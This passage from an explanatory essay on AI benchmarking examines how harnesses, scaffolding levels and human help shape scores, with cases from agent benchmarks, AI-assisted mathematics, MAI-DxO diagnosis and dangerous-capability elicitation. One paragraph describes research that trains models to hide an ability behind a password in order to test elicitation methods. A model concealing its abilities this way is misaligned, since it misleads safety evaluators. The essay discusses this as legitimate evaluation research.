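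Even an exact compute-equivalent gain would measure how much human help improved performance on one test, not how much effort or information went into that help. Measuring the gain in several domains is more useful for judging generality. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which people trained to follow instructions, had an estimated gain of more than 3,900 when human judges compared models' replies with a fine-tuned baseline model's, but no gain on many standard language tests.

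### Naming the harness with the score

Outsiders can calculate few of these measures unless developers describe what they did. Zhang and colleagues, who attributed most of the variation in scores in their software experiment to the harness, want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" on which developers list the system's limits, tools, handling of memory, rules for retrying and stopping, records, checks on the model's work, and permissions. The card for the most elaborate harness in their experiment lists limits of 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and 32,000 tokens of context.

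The card has no field for hours of human work, discarded versions or what the designers knew about the test. Two teams could submit identical cards even if one had chosen its settings before seeing the test and the other had tried hundreds of combinations on it. Zhang and colleagues accept that disclosure alone may not prevent developers from choosing a harness that favours their model. They also want testers to either use one harness for every model or vary the harness systematically.

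A list of features can also hide how much of the task the harness performs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) studies this with ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects simulated trade records from an unreliable online service. The agent must request every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records. The paper defines three "scaffolding levels" that divide this work differently between the harness and the model.

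| Level | What the harness does | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nearly everything, including retries, cleaning and submission | Fills in a template | Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100 |
| L1 | Requests the pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after an error | Models never chose to skip in 120 attempts |
| L2 | Provides the basic tools | Everything else | Eight models averaged between 0 and 0.974 out of 1 |

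At L0, a script with no language model scored 96.8, so the benchmark was measuring almost nothing about the models. The original scoring method made this worse by checking the format of the records but not whether they were true, so invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones. The L2 results use a different method that compares the submitted records with the true ones and penalises missing and wrong entries.

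Better scoring alone was not enough. Under the new method, all seven models tested on one task got a perfect score at L0 because the harness was still doing the work. At L2, their scores ranged from 0 to 1.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that the model must make every decision that a benchmark is supposed to measure. If the harness makes some of them, testers should either hand those decisions to the model or report the score as the whole system's. But leaving everything to the model can cause other problems. Llama 3.3 retrieved most of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2, where it had to write them all out itself. Its score of zero is therefore a poor measure of how well it copes with errors. The levels also describe only what happens during the test, so developers could train a model on thousands of similar tasks and still report an L2 score.

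### Records of human input in mathematics

Mathematicians face a similar problem in deciding how much of a proof to credit to AI. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of human and AI contribution. H means the central ideas are human, C means people and AI both made essential contributions, and A means AI produced essentially all the mathematics. A separate scale from 0 to 4 rates the importance of the result, so that an autonomous solution to a student exercise is not mistaken for a major discovery.

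Feng and colleagues also proposed a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists who contributed what, in order. One card covers a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry. It records three human requests, one for each family of cases, and three correct solutions from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. They rate the paper A2, meaning essentially autonomous and publishable. They rate another paper C2 because Aletheia outlined a proof with the crucial ideas, and people worked out the details and found simpler arguments. For levels C and A, they suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and outputs, and they have published their own.

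The cards cover the conversation that led to a result, but not the work of building the agent or choosing the problem. Aletheia generates solutions, checks them and revises them in a loop that people designed. Without that loop, a version of Gemini Deep Think with the same underlying model solved 8 of 13 Erdős problems, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia because the researchers selected problems that it had already solved.

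Those 13 problems were among 700 that Aletheia attempted. The researchers could judge 200 of the candidate solutions as correct or incorrect. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the intended question. A card for one success would leave out the failures, much as a single benchmark score leaves out the other prompts a developer tried. Feng and colleagues report the success rate separately.

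*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for the amount of human intervention in any kind of research. It warns that the levels do not measure scientific merit, since a system at level 5 may produce trivial or incorrect work. A single level can also hide differences between tasks. The team behind *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and online search, instead used contributors' assessments to rate AI's role separately in each part of the model's development. Its scale for running experiments ranges from AI helping with code to AI choosing the research questions.

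### Does anyone comply?

Some teams disclose such information voluntarily, but common standards are still at an early stage. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, appeared in June. Leiden University (2026) summarises its main request as disclosing the AI tools, prompts and methods behind a result. In July, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) reported that researchers still had no shared standard for such disclosure, and the International Science Council (2026) was supporting a consultation to develop one.

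After OpenAI announced in September that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, Woit (2026) complained in *A Modest Proposal* that such announcements gave no information about how the result was achieved. This was an exaggeration, since OpenAI had given some details of the agents' workflow and the number of tokens they used. Woit wanted mathematicians to demand the prompts, training data and dates as well. One reader objected that anyone can check a proof without knowing what inspired it, which is true, but a correct proof does not show how much of the work people did.

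Zhang and colleagues say that developers rarely disclose the harness for agent benchmarks, but give no figure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined seven existing benchmarks and found none that both controlled the scaffolding level and reported the worst results across repeated runs. The evidence is better for older papers, few of which reported the number of training trials.

Even willing contributors may leave things out. In *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, Tao (January 2026) discussed how people should report AI help when they submit proofs to a shared project. Tao thought contributors would find a voluntary statement "all too easy to forget" and asked whether the submission system could prompt everyone to declare either that they had used AI or that the code was human-written.

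## When should the whole engineered system be credited?

An evaluator with a complete record of human help must still decide whether to subtract it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software will run it with all the instructions and tools its makers added, so a score without them is of little use to the hospital. A government that wants to know what people could do with a new model also needs a score that includes the engineering.

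### The case for counting everything

Hardly anyone uses a model on its own. A law firm that buys one connects it to the firm's documents, writes instructions, notices mistakes and fixes what it can. A score that leaves out this work measures a different system from the one the firm will use. OpenAI made a similar argument for testing its models on ARC-AGI-3 with the memory settings it uses in its own products. Davidson and colleagues also found that improving a finished model is cheap compared with training one, so testers should expect people to do it.

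Governments have the same reason to count the whole system, and they also have to consider systems built by strangers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's mission as giving governments evidence about the safety of the most advanced AI. The institute tests abilities that could pose risks, and those risks depend on what anyone with access to a model can build around it. If a company lets the public download a model's weights, it cannot take them back, so even harnesses that nobody has written yet are relevant.

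Suppose experts decide that a model needs strong safeguards if it can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. The bare model completes 20%. With a harness that a competent team could write in a month, it completes 55%. An evaluator who reported only the 20% would miss the danger, even if that figure fairly measures how the model handles tasks nobody has prepared it for.

Evaluators measuring generality make a narrow system look general if they credit it for too much human help, while evaluators measuring risk make a dangerous system look harmless if they credit it for too little.

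### Searching for the upper limit

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that identifying dangerous abilities requires testing models at the upper limit of what they can do. Prompts, tools and other additions can raise performance after training, and evaluators who leave them out may underestimate the model.

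A success in these tests is more informative than a failure. A model that completes a dangerous task once can do so at least some of the time, but if it fails, the evaluator learns only that this team, with this budget, did not get it to succeed.

The right amount of engineering effort depends on whose use of the system the evaluators are simulating. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy directed testers to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as a harness, fine-tuning and expert prompts. It also called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework similarly aimed to approximate everything its assumed adversary could get out of a model, using the best available harnesses.

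Evaluators can show how their results improved with effort to argue that more work would change little. Suppose a team's first week of work raises a score from 40% to 52%, the second week adds 4 points and the third adds 1.3. If each later week also adds a third as much as the one before, the score will level off at 58%. But this forecast covers only more work of the same kind. A team that had only reworded GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt for ARC-AGI-3 could have seen its gains level off and still missed the much larger gain from OpenAI's memory settings.

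Evaluators can also test their methods on a model whose abilities they already know. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers train models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then check whether elicitation techniques can find it without the password. If a technique misses the planted ability, evaluators know not to rely on it alone. If it finds the ability, that is weaker evidence that the technique is reliable, because an ability that nobody planted may be harder to find. The paper notes that people have sometimes discovered what a model could do long after its release.

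Some failures, such as a crash in the testing software, have little to do with ability. Evaluators call these spurious and may leave them out, but METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that mislabelling real failures as spurious can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and the testers dismiss 25 of the 40 failures, so they report a success rate of 60/75, or 80%. If ten of those 25 failures were real, the rate should be 60/85, or about 71%.

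Overestimates can also do harm by leading a developer to withhold a safe and useful model. METR (2024) therefore designed its example protocol for testing autonomous systems to avoid being overly conservative. Held-out tasks are as necessary here as in any other evaluation. Even with all these checks, evaluators can make it plausible, but cannot prove, that they are near the upper limit.

### Microsoft's panel of imaginary doctors

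Whether to credit the whole engineered system can depend heavily on the question being asked, as a medical system called MAI-DxO shows. Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science* in October 2026, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the research. The player, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. Another model marks the diagnosis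 using a guide that physicians wrote, and the researchers add up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

MAI-DxO is a harness for playing this game. Microsoft's designers, with advice from physicians, had a single language model act as five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
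- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be just as informative.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model considered from the start whether the patient had been exposed to a poison in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a test and got the diagnosis right for $795.

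Across all 304 cases, o3 scored 78.6% with the simple prompt and 81.9% with MAI-DxO, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average cost of diagnosis fell by about 40%, from $7,850 to $4,735. Running several panels and combining their conclusions raised accuracy to 85.5%. Weaker models gained more from MAI-DxO than o3 did, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

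The *Science* study used newer models as well. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report, gives these results for the complex cases:

| Who made the diagnosis | Simple prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 72% | Almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% (no AI) | — |

GPT-5 led the physicians by 43 points with a simple prompt and by 47 with MAI-DxO, so the model accounted for about nine-tenths of the lead. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the harness accounted for more than two-thirds of the lead.

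GPT-5 scored about 7 points higher than GPT-5.5 with the simple prompt, but about 4 points lower with MAI-DxO. The simple-prompt scores would have misled a hospital choosing a model to use with MAI-DxO. This is good evidence for testing the system that people will use.

The result is weaker evidence about everyday medicine. All the journal's cases involve an illness that is hard to identify, so the 2025 exercises could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in a healthy person. Specialists and hospital teams, who would normally handle such cases, did not take part in either study. Begeek reports that adding MAI-DxO to the models made almost no difference to cost or accuracy on emergency cases.

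Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will talk to the AI in addition to their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. That trial should show more about MAI-DxO's usefulness than another set of journal cases.

### People use tools too

A fair comparison between people and machines requires that both get similar help and similar notice of the test. People take notes, look things up and spend years in training, and nobody would judge a surgeon without instruments. It therefore seems unfair to treat a machine's performance without tools as its real ability. A test without tools is not inherently fairer than one with them, but this does not justify giving a machine unlimited help.

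Much of the unequal help in Nori and colleagues' study favoured the machines. The 21 physicians worked alone and scored 19.9% on average. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because they might have found the published cases. A language model already has a great deal of medical literature in its weights, so a ban on looking things up mainly affects people. The physicians in the *Science* study had reference materials and scored 36%, though other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

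The physicians also had no panel. A closer human equivalent would be five doctors discussing each case, or one doctor following the same five-part procedure. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with hospital teams.

The physicians also had less chance to prepare for the test. Microsoft's designers developed the harness on 248 cases from the same journal series and could see which changes helped. They kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until the design was final, which helps prevent tuning the harness to particular cases, but they still knew what kind of case to expect and how the exercise worked. The physicians saw only cases from the hidden set, and nobody told them whether their diagnoses were right, so they could not learn from their mistakes. Researchers could reduce this difference by letting physicians practise on the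 248 older cases with the answers.

Medical school doesn't offset this advantage, because it prepares doctors for patients in general, much as pretraining on medical texts prepares a model. MAI-DxO's designers prepared it for this particular exercise.

Some researchers have tried to equalise the conditions. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares an AI agent called MIRA with two groups of physicians who worked on the patient cases under identical conditions. But identical conditions can still favour one side. Doctors are used to seeing and examining patients, whereas a language model loses nothing when the whole encounter is in text. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 raised the same problem.

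Giving people more tools does not always close the gap. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the model's median score was 89% on written cases about how to treat patients. Physicians scored 34% with conventional resources and 41% with GPT-4, which still left them 48 points behind. But GPT-4 was a much older model, so the physicians' help was not equivalent to the model they were compared with.

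If a hospital's doctors will use the system as an adviser, the useful comparison is between doctors with it and doctors without it, and the hospital may not need the contest. Safety evaluators can measure risk similarly, by comparing what people achieve on a task with and without a model's help. In both cases, the tested system includes the person as well as the harness.

### Where nobody has done the work

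Nori and colleagues call MAI-DxO's techniques "general-purpose", citing the improvements they brought to models from several companies. This shows that the harness works with many models, not that it works on many kinds of task. The designers built it for medical diagnosis, so it is a task-specific harness, although parts of it could be useful elsewhere. Dr. Challenger's search for contrary evidence might help a mechanic find a fault in an engine, but somebody would have to replace the instructions about choosing medical tests.

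The harness added 15 points on one set of medical cases but almost nothing on the emergency cases, perhaps because emergencies leave less room for a clever choice of questions and tests. In this small test, the gain on one set of cases did not predict the gain on another, even within medicine.

A score achieved through heavy preparation is a poor guide to how a system will perform in domains it hasn't been prepared for. Suppose a company spends six months building a harness for insurance claims and raises a model's score from 45% to 85%. If the company then gives the system tax returns with no further work, 45% is probably the better forecast, though tax returns may be easier or harder than claims. If it is willing to spend another six months on tax returns, 85% may be a reasonable target. The insurance result is useful for both forecasts if the company reports both scores and the work it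 did to raise the first to the second.

The same distinction applies to the claims that people might base on MAI-DxO's results.

| Claim | Do the results support it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a system that beats generalists working alone on difficult written cases | Yes | The same test against specialists and teams |
| Hospitals should use the system | Only partly | A trial with ordinary patients |
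| GPT-5 can diagnose many of these cases without a specialised harness | Yes, since it scored 78.9% with a simple prompt | New cases published after its training |
| The system would do as well in a field for which nobody had prepared it | No | The same system, unchanged, on tasks from an unfamiliar field |

Evaluators can avoid some confusion by stating, before they see the results, which claim they intend to test. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. An evaluator who had registered a test of usefulness would find it harder to present a high score as evidence of generality.

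Safety evaluators also have a reason to measure performance with little preparation, even though they look for the upper limit. Few groups could make a model dangerous in some field if it took a team of experts six months, but many more people could if it took an amateur an afternoon. The highest score would be the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to report how much work and expertise it took to reach it.
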